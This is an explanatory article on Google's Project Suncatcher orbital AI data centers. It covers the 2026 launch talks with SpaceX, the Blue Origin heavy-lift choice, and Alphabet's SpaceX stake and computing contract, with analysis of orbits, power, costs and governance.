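# Google's talks with SpaceX on launching AI data centers into orbit

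## What an orbital data center is

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of linked satellites, that runs large computing jobs in space on solar power. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a research program to run its own AI chips on clusters of solar-powered satellites. On May 12, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google was negotiating with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, over launches for the project. SpaceX has its own plan for orbital data centers, which would make it a competitor. By December, a Google prototype had flown on a SpaceX rocket and responded to a prompt from orbit, and Google had given its first large Suncatcher launch to another company, Blue Origin.

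### What an AI data center does

A data center on the ground is a building full of computers, with the storage, network equipment, power supply and cooling they need. For AI, it does two kinds of work. *Training* produces a model. Thousands of chips run enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the model, measure its errors and adjust the numbers inside it to reduce them, often for weeks or months. The chips must constantly exchange results, so slow connections between them delay the whole job. *Inference* is the use of a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. It is easier to move into space because a single answer occupies far fewer chips and only a little text goes in and comes out.

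Training and inference both consist largely of multiplying matrices, which are big grids of numbers. An ordinary processor does this slowly because it fetches numbers from memory, makes one calculation and stores the result before it starts the next. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that most AI companies use, has thousands of arithmetic units working at once; Google Cloud's technical guide *TPU architecture* puts the usual number at 2,500 to 5,000. But a GPU still has to access memory between steps. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) avoids this during a matrix multiplication because each multiplier passes its result directly to its neighbor. In Trillium, the TPU generation that Google has tested for use in space, the multipliers are arranged in grids of 256 by 256. This design makes TPUs less flexible, and they cannot run a word processor, for example.

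Operators mount the chips in racks, cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator. By 2027, one advanced rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to the International Energy Agency report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Such a rack can also weigh more than a pickup truck, which matters when launching it on a rocket.

The same agency expects the world's data centers to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. That would be only about 3 percent of global demand, but getting power to a particular site on time is difficult. According to *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), an engineering study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the constraint is much more about grid connections, transmission lines and waiting times for equipment than the amount of energy available over a year. In the projections it uses,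 American data centers alone would need an additional 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts of average power each year from 2023 to 2028. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

An orbital data center generates its own power, so it doesn't have to wait for a grid connection. Like a data center on the ground, though, it needs high-bandwidth memory for its AI chips. The IEA reports a shortage of that memory and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027.

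### The orbit

Most proposals use low Earth orbit, the region below about 2,000 kilometers. The European Space Agency's guide *Types of orbits* explains that the limit lies there because the Van Allen belts, zones of charged particles higher up, create a harsh environment for spacecraft. Low orbits are also the cheapest to reach, and signals take only a few milliseconds to travel up and back.

A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, and in most orbits it passes through the Earth's shadow on every lap. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, a paper by Google researchers (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), places its example satellite cluster at 650 kilometers. At that height, a satellite whose orbit crosses the middle of the shadow is in the dark for about 36 percent of each lap. To run computers without a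 break, it would need heavy batteries and extra solar panels to charge them.

The dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit avoids most of this. A satellite in it flies along the line between day and night, above places where the Sun is rising or setting, so the Sun stays to one side. The plane of an ordinary orbit would point in a nearly fixed direction while the Earth traveled around the Sun, and after three months the satellite would be passing over places where it is noon and midnight. Engineers prevent this by using the Earth's slight bulge at the equator, whose pull slowly turns the plane of an orbit at a speed that depends on the orbit's height and tilt. At 650 kilometers, a tilt of about 98 degrees to the equator, which takes the satellite close to both poles, makes the plane turn exactly once a year and so keep pace with the Sun.

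The tilt of the Earth's axis puts part of this orbit in shadow around one of the two solstices, so its sunlight is not quite constant, though people often describe it that way. Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026), in *Rings in the Sky*, a study of how such satellites would affect the night sky, calculate that only dawn-dusk orbits above about 1,400 kilometers avoid these eclipses. At Google's 650 kilometers, the same geometry gives an eclipse season of about three months, with up to 20 minutes of darkness in each 98-minute orbit. The eclipses block only a few percent of the year's sunlight. They are more of a problem for the engineers, because the satellite must carry batteries or pause its heavy computing, and its temperature swings each time it enters and leaves the shadow.

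### Eight times the sunlight

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that a solar panel in the right orbit can receive up to eight times as much energy in a year as a panel at mid-latitude on Earth. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to every square meter that faces it, or about 11,900 kilowatt-hours over a year without interruption. At an eighth of that, the panel on Earth receives about 1,490 kilowatt-hours per square meter a year, or a little over four a day, equivalent to about four hours of strong noon sunshine.

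Clear air accounts for little of the difference in solar energy between orbit and the ground. At noon on the equator, about 1,000 watts per square meter reach the ground under a clear sky, and a panel above the atmosphere would receive 1.4 times as much. Avoiding night doubles that advantage. The remaining factor of almost three comes from clouds and from the low Sun of mornings, evenings and winters, when light strikes a fixed panel at a slant and passes through more air.

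The advantage of "up to" eight times depends on the ground panel used for comparison. A panel in a desert, or one that turns to follow the Sun, does better than the one in Google's comparison, and a site that collected 2,400 kilowatt-hours a year would bring the ratio down to five. The figure also measures sunlight per square meter of panel, not cost. A company on the ground can buy eight panels for each one on the satellite and install them without a rocket, but they will produce no power at night. *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025), Google's announcement of the project, accordingly mentions nearly continuous power and smaller batteries alongside the factor of eight.

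### Two ideas that are not orbital data centers

Satellites already process some of their own data. A high-resolution Earth-observation satellite can take 1 to 2 terabytes of images in a day, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Space AI Infrastructure* that a typical radio link would need 10 to 20 hours to send them down. The satellite is in contact with a ground station only for short passes. An onboard computer can discard the useless images and transmit the rest, or transmit only the finding that somebody wanted. This is a sound reason to put a computer in orbit, but the data are collected in space and the computer can be small. *Data Centers in Space* (2026), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, suggests that these onboard systems may be closer to maturity than large orbital centers for training AI.

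Space-based solar power is a much older proposal. Isaac Asimov described it in a short story in 1941, and a technical design followed in 1968. Satellites would collect sunlight, turn it into microwaves and beam them to antennas on the ground, which would feed electricity into the grid. Each conversion wastes energy. ESA's *Frequently Asked Questions on Space-Based Solar Power* estimates that the scheme could still be worthwhile if 10 to 15 percent of the power falling on the satellite's panels reached the grid, but says that even this requires better components than are available today.

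Project Suncatcher would use its solar electricity in orbit to run AI chips there, so it wouldn't need a microwave beam to send power to Earth. Users' questions would travel up by radio and the answers would come back the same way. A text conversation takes only a few kilobytes in each direction, which a radio link can handle. But Google would have to launch the computers as well as the solar panels.

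Turyshev considers general computing for customers on Earth the hardest use to justify putting in orbit. A satellite that sorts its own images benefits from doing the work in space, and computing hardware on a communications satellite can share the antennas and staff that the operator already pays for. A chatbot in orbit has neither advantage, since its users and most of its data are on the ground, and an ordinary data center can also serve those users.

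### Power, heat, radiation and data

An orbital data center must generate power, lose heat, survive radiation and move data. Turyshev calculates that a spacecraft supplying one megawatt to its computers in a sunny orbit would need 5,640 square meters of solar panels, allowing for aging and the power the spacecraft itself uses. A modern rack of GPUs draws about 120 kilowatts, so a single rack would need about 680 square meters of panels, roughly the area of two and a half tennis courts.

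Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. Space has no air or water to carry the heat away, so the satellite needs radiators, which are panels that give off heat as infrared light. The same calculation gives a radiator area of about 300 square meters for the rack.

Radiation affects chips in two ways. It wears them out over the years, and a single particle can flip a bit in a calculation at any moment. If the computer then produces a wrong result without reporting an error, engineers call it silent data corruption. Technicians replace faulty chips on the ground, but this is impractical in orbit. The simplest remedy that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues offer is to include spares at launch.

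Data have to move between satellites and down to Earth. Google plans to fly the satellites close together and connect them with laser beams, called optical inter-satellite links, in place of a data center's cables. The connection to the ground is harder, since the atmosphere disturbs a laser and a low satellite is in range of a ground station only briefly. Turyshev calculates that a one-megawatt spacecraft running at half load, with a steady link of 10 gigabits per second, could exchange about 9 gigabytes for every kilowatt-hour of computing. Chatbot conversations need far less, but a job that constantly reads from large archives on the ground could need more. For training data, *What if AI data centres were put in space?* (Vale, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, mentions the possibility of carrying the storage up by spacecraft.

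### Buying a launch

Launch companies offer several ways to get this hardware into orbit. On a rideshare launch, many customers' small satellites travel together. This is the cheap way to fly a prototype, but the customer has to accept the rocket's date and destination. A customer with a large satellite or a batch of satellites buys a dedicated flight and chooses the orbit and, within limits, the schedule. Companies that plan to launch hundreds of satellites usually sign long-term contracts that reserve a series of flights over several years, sometimes on a rocket still in development.

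Three rockets come up repeatedly in accounts of Suncatcher. Falcon 9, SpaceX's established rocket, can lift about 17 tonnes to low Earth orbit when its first stage is recovered for reuse; its upper stage is not reusable. Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, is designed to be fully reusable, and Google's researchers assume it can carry 200 tonnes. New Glenn, built by Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin, has a reusable first stage and a capacity of about 45 tonnes. Starship and New Glenn are heavy-lift rockets, meaning they can carry tens of tonnes to low Earth orbit.

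A full data center would need a rocket of that size, though a prototype would not. Vale estimates that one gigawatt of computing, about the scale of the largest centers under construction on the ground, could weigh more than 10,000 tonnes in orbit. That would be over three times the total payload launched worldwide in 2025. Falcon 9 would need almost 600 flights to lift it, about twice the number of launches worldwide that year. Starship would need 50 at the capacity Google assumes.

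## The launch talks reported in May 2026

### What *The Wall Street Journal* reported

On May 12, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google and SpaceX were discussing a rocket-launch deal, citing unnamed "people familiar with the discussions". One of them said Google was also discussing a possible deal with other launch companies. In the version of the article carried by the Greek newspaper *To Vima*, SpaceX had not responded to a request for comment, and there was no comment from Google.

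Google confirmed the talks the same day. Neither company had replied when Babu wrote the first Reuters story on them, but an updated version, *Google in talks with SpaceX for Suncatcher orbital data center project* (Babu and Singh, 2026), reported that Google had acknowledged discussions with SpaceX and others. *Google in Talks With SpaceX, Others About Future Launches for Project Suncatcher* (McLaughlin, 2026) gives the fullest version of the statement, which a Google spokesperson wrote to McLaughlin: "We have been in discussions with SpaceX and others regarding future Suncatcher launches." SpaceX did not reply to her or Reuters.

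Before that statement, the claim about other launch companies rested on one anonymous person. Google has now put both parts of the story on the record, so it hardly matters who the Journal's sources were or why they talked. The spokesperson was cautious, though, mentioning discussions about launches without calling them negotiations over a deal or giving details. *SpaceX and Google negotiating deal to launch data centers into space*, a post on the spaceflight blog Behind the Black, described the negotiations as "advanced", a word neither the Journal nor Google had used.

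The talks were reported without a price, a number of launches, any dates or the name of a rocket. Of these, the rocket would reveal the most about Google's intentions. Falcon 9 was already flying several times a week and could have carried a few test satellites, but its prices are many times higher than Google thinks would be affordable for an orbital data center. Starship might bring the price down far enough for a large cluster, but it was still in development. Google would therefore have been discussing its next experiment if the rocket was Falcon 9, but could have been discussing capacity for years ahead if it was Starship. Behind the Black said that nobody outside the talks knew which rocket was being discussed, and that it could be both.

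### Buying a ride

Some coverage gave the impression that the two companies would build data centers together. The headline of *Google, SpaceX In Talks To Launch Orbital Data Centers*, from the commercial property news site Bisnow, can be read that way. The article begins by describing "a potential data center partnership" and explains only later that SpaceX would carry Google's equipment. Tom's Hardware also used the word "partnership" in the headline of *Google reportedly in talks with SpaceX to launch its orbital data centers*. The Journal may have encouraged this reading by writing that a launch deal would put the companies "in partnership" as they prepared to compete.

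The Journal's story was about buying launches. Under an ordinary launch contract, the customer supplies a finished satellite, the launch company puts it into the agreed orbit, and the customer operates it from then on. Under such a contract, Google would pay SpaceX for the launch, own the satellites and the TPUs on board, and use or sell the computing power. A joint data center would need a different agreement, such as one to share ownership or to put Google's chips on SpaceX's satellites. Neither the Journal nor Google mentioned such an agreement.

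Another deal probably added to the confusion. The week before, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX's data center in Memphis and expressed interest in working with SpaceX to develop several gigawatts of computing in orbit. That orbital work would be much closer to a joint project, and most reports on the Google talks mentioned it a few paragraphs down.

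Behind the Black left open whether Google wanted a partner or only a launch. Google's statement strongly suggests it wanted only a launch, because Suncatcher is Google's own program and the spokesperson said the discussions were about launches for it.

### Why Google would buy from a competitor

Anyone who wants to launch satellites has to consider working with SpaceX, the Journal wrote. SpaceX made 165 launches in 2025, up from 134 the year before. By Tom's Hardware's count, the 2025 total was more than the rest of the world combined. Many of those flights carried satellites for SpaceX's own internet service, Starlink, so the total overstates the capacity available to customers. Still, no other Western company comes close. Blue Origin had expected to launch New Glenn six to eight times in 2025 but managed two, Fortune (2026) reported.

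One risk of depending on a competitor for launches, however, is higher cost. Tom's Hardware cites estimates that a Falcon 9 launch costs SpaceX around $2,700 per kilogram, and that a customer would pay at least $3,400 or so, even with the rocket completely full. If those figures are right, Google would pay about a quarter more per kilogram than SpaceX, and the difference would go to its competitor. This would hardly matter for a few test satellites, but it would be a lasting disadvantage for a full-scale data center, which might weigh thousands of tonnes.

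The other risk is that SpaceX could put its own satellites first. It has applied to US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for orbital data centers, which would take an enormous number of flights. Baiju Bhatt, the founder of Cowboy Space, a startup that also wants to run data centers in orbit, expects rockets to remain "very, very scarce" for three or four years and thinks their makers will increasingly concentrate on their own payloads. Cowboy Space is therefore building its own rocket, with a first launch planned before the end of 2028, according to Quartz (2026). Bhatt had just used this argument to raise $275 million, so he is not a neutral observer, but SpaceX's application gives Google a good reason to share his concern.

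Other satellite operators have faced this choice, and several bought launches from SpaceX. OneWeb, whose internet satellites compete with Starlink, used Russian Soyuz rockets until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It signed a contract with SpaceX within weeks and was launching satellites on Falcon 9 by December.

AST SpaceMobile, a more recent case, competes with Starlink in connecting satellites directly to ordinary mobile phones. The company wanted to launch as many as 60 satellites in 2026 and did not rely on SpaceX alone, but a flight of Blue Origin's New Glenn carrying one of them went wrong in April. Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin’s New Glenn rocket explodes during prelaunch testing at Cape Canaveral* (2026) reports that the next New Glenn blew up on its launch pad during an engine test on May 28. Less than three weeks later, SpaceX launched three of AST's satellites on a Falcon 9. In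 both cases, the operator's alternative had failed and SpaceX had a rocket available, and neither operator seems to have suffered for being a competitor.

Amazon tried to launch its internet satellites without SpaceX. In 2022 it ordered up to 83 launches from three other companies, though none of the new rockets it was counting on had flown. Up to 27 of the launches were to be on New Glenn, according to Sacra's investor note *Kuiper Anchors New Glenn Launches*. New Glenn did not fly until January 2025. Amazon's license required it to have half of its satellites in orbit by mid-2026. With time running short, it bought three launches on SpaceX's Falcon 9 at the end of 2023.

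Amazon has not given up on the alternatives, however. *Rocket megadeal* (Wall, 2026) reports that it ordered 120 launches on New Glenn on December 3, 2026. Amazon is an unusual customer because Jeff Bezos founded both it and Blue Origin, so avoiding a competitor is not the only reason for its choices. Still, its experience suggests that a rich customer can largely do without SpaceX if it is willing to wait, and that a deadline makes this much harder.

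Google is rich and has no such deadline that is publicly known, so it needed SpaceX less than OneWeb or AST did. But switching to Blue Origin would still mean buying from a competitor, since Blue Origin plans its own orbital data center, Project Sunrise, made up of 51,600 satellites working together. It makes sense for a customer in this position to talk to several launch companies and let them bid against each other. The "and others" in Google's statement fits that approach.

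### Why SpaceX would sell to one

SpaceX routinely launches competitors' satellites. On May 6, six days before the Journal's report, Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX "launches hundreds of satellites for competitors with fair terms and pricing". He was explaining why it would also sell computing power to other AI companies. The claim about launches is plausible, given SpaceX's work for OneWeb and AST, but Musk is vouching for his own company's fairness, and the contract prices are confidential. A few hundred satellites would be a small share of the 14,844 payloads SpaceX had placed in orbit by then.

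The launch revenue from Google would have been modest too, at least at first. A dedicated Falcon 9 flight sells for roughly $70 million. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, reports that Google agreed in June to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing power on the ground. One month of that contract would pay for about a dozen Falcon 9 flights. Launches for Suncatcher could become a large source of income only if Google built a full-scale data center in orbit, which would compete with SpaceX's own.

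Many commentators gave more weight to SpaceX's plan to go public that summer. Orbital data centers were central to the company's pitch to investors. The Journal called the technology "unproven" and "speculative", but investors might take it more seriously if a company with Google's engineering resources was prepared to pay for launches. People already expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion, and Tom's Hardware thought the news could raise the share price.

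A launch order would have been only a limited endorsement, though. It would have shown that Google trusted SpaceX's rockets, which few investors doubted, and that Google thought orbital computing was worth testing, which it had announced six months earlier. It would not have endorsed the satellites that SpaceX intended to build. An investor might even have seen it as bad news, because Google designs its own AI chips and would be a strong competitor in orbit. Anthropic's interest in using SpaceX's orbital data centers helped the pitch more, because it suggested that SpaceX might find customers for them.

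The share sale also isn't needed to explain the talks, because SpaceX took OneWeb's business in 2022, when it had no share offering to promote. The sale may have made the talks more attractive to SpaceX, or made someone more willing to tell a reporter about them, but there is no public evidence of either.

### Musk, Page and Pichai

A deal would have been awkward for Musk personally. He and Google's co-founder Larry Page were once friends, but they fell out over AI safety. By Musk's account, Page accused him of favoring his own species over future digital minds. Musk then helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a counterweight to Google. Babu pointed out that an agreement with Google would be the second time in a few weeks that Musk had made peace with an AI company he had publicly criticized, after Anthropic.

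The quarrel had never stopped the two companies from doing business. Google invested early in SpaceX and still owned 6.1 percent of it in May 2026. The price and the availability of a suitable rocket are probably better guides than the personal history to whether they would sign a launch contract.

Google had given a rough timetable in November 2025, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Fox News that the company would start with "tiny racks of machines" in satellites, test them and then scale up. He said that, "a decade or so away", people would see this as "a more normal way to build data centers". Much of the coverage in May repeated the second remark, which can make it sound like a comment on the talks, but Pichai made it six months before they were reported.

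Taken literally, the prediction puts normal use of orbital data centers at around 2035. It came from the head of the company running the project, who gave no figures with it. But it suggests that in 2026 Google needed launches for its first prototypes and then for a larger test, and didn't need to reserve hundreds. Google had planned to launch two prototypes with the satellite company Planet Labs by early 2027.

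### What came of the talks

As of early December 2026, neither Google nor SpaceX appears to have announced a launch agreement for Suncatcher beyond a place on one shared flight. On September 24, Google said that a prototype would fly on SpaceX's Transporter-18 mission, according to *Google's AI Satellite Prototype Launches on SpaceX October 1* (The News International, 2026). The satellite reached orbit on October 1, as Google confirmed in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (Beals, 2026). It was one of 130 payloads on the rocket, according to *Watch SpaceX launch Google AI satellite, 129 other payloads to orbit today* (Wall, 2026).

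This flight is weak evidence that the talks succeeded. SpaceX sells places on its rideshare missions at a list price, which was $7,000 per kilogram in February 2026, and hundreds of small customers have bought them. Google or Planet could have booked a place without the kind of negotiation the Journal described.

The June contract for computing power gives Google access to Nvidia chips in SpaceX's data centers on the ground, so it is not a launch deal either. It is by far the largest agreement between the two companies to become public in 2026.

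On November 19, Google announced that it had chosen Blue Origin's New Glenn rather than SpaceX for its first heavy-lift Suncatcher launch (*We're partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch*, Beals, 2026). The flight is planned for the first quarter of 2029, and each satellite could have about as much computing capacity as one data-center rack (*Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch*, EconoTimes, 2026). Blue Origin did not disclose the value of the contract or the number of satellites. One concern about New Glenn was the explosion in May, after which Blue Origin promised to resume flights by the end of the year (*Blue Origin vows to resume New Glenn flights by year's end*, Spaceflight Now, 2026). Because its launch is planned for 2029, Google has more time to wait for repairs than AST did.

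Google has not explained why it chose Blue Origin over SpaceX. Blue Origin may have offered a better price, or Google may have been reluctant to depend on a competitor in which it owns shares. The talks with SpaceX may also have continued. Google called the New Glenn flight its "first" heavy-lift launch for the project, which implies that it expects to buy more, and nothing it has announced rules out SpaceX as a supplier.

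Google and SpaceX could also have signed a launch contract without announcing it. SpaceX disclosed the computing deal in a regulatory filing, but that deal is worth about $30 billion. A single launch, at a few tens of millions of dollars, might not require disclosure. The lack of an announcement is therefore stronger evidence against a large series of launches than against a small order.

| Date | Event |
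|---|---|
| November 2025 | Google announces Project Suncatcher and plans two prototype satellites by early 2027. |
| January 2026 | SpaceX applies to launch up to a million satellites for orbital data centers. |
| May 6, 2026 | Musk says that SpaceX will sell computing power to other AI companies. |
| May 12, 2026 | *The Wall Street Journal* reports launch talks between Google and SpaceX, and Google confirms them. |
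| May 28, 2026 | A New Glenn rocket explodes on its launch pad during a test. |
| June 5, 2026 | SpaceX discloses that Google will pay it $920 million a month for computing power on the ground. |
| September 24, 2026 | Google announces that its prototype will fly on a SpaceX rideshare mission. |
| October 1, 2026 | SpaceX launches the prototype with 129 other payloads. |
| November 19, 2026 | Google gives its first heavy-lift Suncatcher launch, planned for early 2029, to Blue Origin. |
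| December 3, 2026 | Amazon orders 120 New Glenn launches for its internet satellites. |

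## Alphabet's stake in SpaceX and its computing contract

Google had owned part of SpaceX for eleven years when it discussed launches for Suncatcher, and in June 2026 it agreed to become one of SpaceX's largest customers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports the shares in its accounts.

### A smaller stake than the headlines gave

In 2015, Google and the fund manager Fidelity invested $1 billion in SpaceX for a combined stake of about 10 percent, according to Fortune (2025). The deal valued SpaceX at around $10 billion. Don Harrison, now Google's president of global partnerships and corporate development, joined SpaceX's board in February 2015, according to Business Reporter.

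The 6.1 percent that the Journal gave in May 2026 came from a filing in Alaska, where companies must report anyone who owns 5 percent or more. Bloomberg's *Alphabet Poised for $100 Billion Windfall on SpaceX Investment* (2026) gives the exact figure as 6.11 percent at the end of 2025. That figure was out of date by May because SpaceX had acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, on February 2, and the merger reduced existing shareholders' percentages. Osipov cites a Bloomberg estimate that Google was left with about 5 percent.

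Later share counts point to a lower figure. Google held about 555 million shares in the fall, up from 551.2 million, according to *谷歌高管哈里森辞去 SpaceX董事会职务* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. SpaceX expected to have about 13.1 billion shares after its stock-market listing, according to its prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On that count, Google owns about 4.2 percent. The total includes 1.3 billion restricted shares that Musk can already vote but will keep only if SpaceX meets certain targets. For most of these shares, the targets include a colony of a million people on Mars. Without the restricted shares, Google's stake would be about 4.7 percent.

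Some reports still put the stake at 6 percent after the listing. Tolomia (2026), in *Google disclosed a $94 billion SpaceX stake*, got that figure by dividing the stake's value on June 30 by SpaceX's market value in late July, after the share price had fallen by about a third. Using the same share price for both values gives a little over 4 percent.

The difference affects estimates of the stake's value. At $1.75 trillion, one of the valuations under discussion in May, 6.1 percent of SpaceX would have been worth about $107 billion. The June offering price of $135 a share valued the company at almost exactly $1.75 trillion, but Google's shares were worth only about $74 billion.

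| Date in 2026 | Basis | Value of Google's stake |
|---|---|---|
| May | 6.1 percent of an expected $1.75 trillion | $107 billion |
| June, offering price | 551 million shares at $135 | $74 billion |
| June 30 | 551 million shares at $170.86 | $94 billion |
| September 30 | 555 million shares at $150.86 | $84 billion |
| October 28 | 555 million shares at $145.23 | $81 billion |

The stake gives Google very little control. SpaceX has two classes of voting shares. Class A shares trade on the stock market and carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. Musk owns nearly all of the Class B shares and has more than 80 percent of the votes. If Google's shares are all Class A, it has less than 1 percent of the votes.

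### Profits on paper

While SpaceX was private, its shares had no daily market price, but Alphabet could revalue its stake when others traded shares at a new price. In December 2025, for example, SpaceX insiders sold shares at $421 each, or about $84 adjusted for a later five-for-one split. Fortune expected the sale to increase the carrying value of Alphabet's stake, even though Alphabet had sold no shares.

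SpaceX's shares have had a daily market price since they were listed on June 12. At the end of each quarter, Alphabet values its stake at the latest price and records the change since the previous quarter as a gain or loss. This is included in "other income", which is separate from the operating profit from advertising, cloud computing and Alphabet's other businesses. In the second quarter of 2026, other income was $98 billion, mostly from unrealized gains on SpaceX and one private company.

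*Alphabet’s SpaceX Bet Wiped 55 Cents Off Its Earnings* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter, which its chief financial officer attributed primarily to SpaceX. SpaceX's share price had fallen by $20, which would be a loss of $11 billion on Alphabet's 551 million shares, so gains on other investments probably made up the difference. Alphabet's operating profit rose 30 percent in the same quarter, but its net income fell 24 percent, partly because it had recorded a large investment gain a year earlier.

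Alphabet would have to sell shares to turn any gain on its stake into cash, as MarketWatch's *Google is now a glorified venture-capital fund* (2026) points out, and at the end of June it could not sell freely. Short-term restrictions covered $80 billion of the stake, and a further $14.1 billion was locked up through the third quarter of 2027. Such restrictions are normal after a listing. A 2020 agreement with Google can require SpaceX to register Google's shares for public sale, which would make them easier to sell later.

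### The computing contract

The two companies had worked together on computing before. Chowdhry's *SpaceX*, an article on the 2026 contract, mentions a 2021 partnership in which SpaceX agreed to install Starlink ground stations at Google's data centers and Google Cloud supplied network connections and computing services.

In 2026 Google became a customer of SpaceX. The contract, which SpaceX disclosed on June 5, a week before its shares began trading, covers about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs on the ground, along with CPUs, memory and other equipment. According to SpaceX's filing, as quoted in the investment newsletter *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors, 2026), Google is to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029. The 33 payments total about $30.4 billion.

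Google could start using part of the capacity before October, at a reduced fee that SpaceX did not disclose, while SpaceX brought the rest into service. SpaceX had until September 30 to provide all the GPUs, with a one-month grace period. If SpaceX still fell short, Google could cancel immediately or accept fewer GPUs and pay proportionally less (The News International, *SpaceX signs multi-year cloud deal with Google ahead of planned IPO*, 2026).

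Either company can also end the contract for any reason by giving 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026. If Google gave notice on the first possible day, it would pay for October to December and roughly three more months. The newsletter therefore puts Google's firm commitment at no more than about $5.5 billion, less than a fifth of the headline figure. The short notice period may suit SpaceX as much as Google. Musk had said that SpaceX asked for one in a similar contract with Anthropic because it might need the computing power back.

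Google has its own AI chips, but it is renting Nvidia's from a competitor because demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses, and for other AI products was stronger than it expected, the company said, according to crypto.news. iAfrica reports that Google had committed more than $180 billion to capital spending in 2026, but building more capacity takes time. Alphabet's capital spending reached $51 billion in the third quarter. Three months of the SpaceX contract cost $2.8 billion, about 5 percent of that, so the contract looks like a supplement to Google's own construction.

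The arrangement seems to have gone ahead. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the near tripling of SpaceX's AI revenue, to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, partly to its deals with Google and Anthropic. On November 29, *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power* (Popa, 2026) reported Musk's claim that Google wanted to rent more capacity. Musk has an interest in saying so, but he said it a month before Google would gain the right to leave the contract, when Google could easily have contradicted him if it was dissatisfied.

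### Could Google profit by flattering SpaceX's valuation?

Google owns part of SpaceX, buys from it and competes with it. One concern is that an owner can make a company look more valuable by becoming its customer. Google's stake gains about $550 million for every dollar that SpaceX's share price rises. The contract gave SpaceX another well-known customer to show investors just before the listing. News reports valued the contract at $30 billion, even though Google could leave after paying a fraction of that.

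Google's 4.2 percent stake in SpaceX is too small for a rise in its value to justify the whole contract. Google will pay about $11 billion a year. To gain as much from its stake, it would need the contract to raise SpaceX's value by about $260 billion for each year of payments. A simpler explanation for the deal is that Google receives computing power, which it says it needs.

A modest overpayment is harder to rule out with this arithmetic. If Google paid 10 percent more than the computing power was worth, it would overpay by about $1.1 billion a year. For Alphabet's stake to gain that much, SpaceX's value would have to rise by only $26 billion, or 1.5 percent of its value at the offering price. But Google would be exchanging cash for a paper gain on shares it could not yet sell, and such a gain can shrink quickly, as it did in the third quarter.

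At the price SpaceX disclosed, Google pays about $8,400 per GPU per month, or roughly $11.50 an hour. Anthropic's contract, at $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, works out to about $3,800 per GPU per month. Google pays more than twice as much per chip, possibly because the chips in its contract are newer and more powerful, or because each comes with more memory and other equipment. Without details of the chip models and other hardware, the comparison can't settle whether Google got a fair price. Google is also an investor in Anthropic, so Anthropic's contract is not a fully independent benchmark.

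### Does the stake weaken competition?

The other concern is that Google might compete less hard against a company it partly owns, though the size of the stake limits this effect too. If Google took a customer from SpaceX and reduced SpaceX's value by $100 million, Google's stake would lose about $4 million. The stake therefore gives Google little reason to hold back on Suncatcher or to buy launches from SpaceX, since Google's share of the profit on those launches would be only about four cents per dollar.

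Alphabet also owns shares in another supplier, Planet Labs, Google's partner on the prototypes, according to 界面's *谷歌母公司Alphabet三季度13F持仓规模达883亿美元，SpaceX为第一大持仓* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Unlike Planet, SpaceX also competes with Alphabet.

Harrison's board seat was a more serious problem than the shares, because a director can expect to see plans, costs and negotiating positions that a small shareholder cannot. Harrison worked for Google while it discussed launches with SpaceX and when it signed the computing contract. There is no public account of whether he stayed out of SpaceX's discussions of either, so it is impossible to say whether the seat gave Google an advantage.

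American antitrust law generally bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies, with exceptions when the competing sales are small. The rule aims to stop competitors from coordinating or sharing secrets through their boards. *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts a spotlight on a16z* (Garfinkle, 2026) describes how partners of the investment firm Sequoia Capital sat on the boards of two delivery companies, an arrangement that an antitrust scholar considered likely illegal. Harrison's position was different because he was a Google executive rather than a director of Alphabet, and he might not count as an officer under the law. No regulator appears to have publicly challenged his board seat, Google's stake or the computing contract.

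### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX said in its June 3 prospectus that its board had judged Harrison independent under Nasdaq rules, after considering that his employer did business with SpaceX. In each of the previous three years, payments between the two companies had not exceeded the larger of $200,000 or 5 percent of revenue.

The computing contract followed two days later. For Google's payments of $11 billion a year to stay within 5 percent of SpaceX's revenue, SpaceX would need to take in more than $220 billion a year. Its contracts with Google and Anthropic, together worth about $26 billion a year, already exceeded its entire 2025 revenue. The board's statement about past years could therefore be accurate but of little use to investors assessing the relationship they were buying into.

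The prospectus also described a policy under which SpaceX's audit committee would review transactions above $120,000 with directors, senior executives, their close relatives and anyone owning more than 5 percent of a class of its common stock. Google owns about 7 percent of the Class A shares if all its shares are in that class, but SpaceX did not include it in its table of 5 percent shareholders. SpaceX planned to adopt the policy when it completed the offering, a week after it signed the computing contract, so it is unclear whether the committee reviewed the deal.

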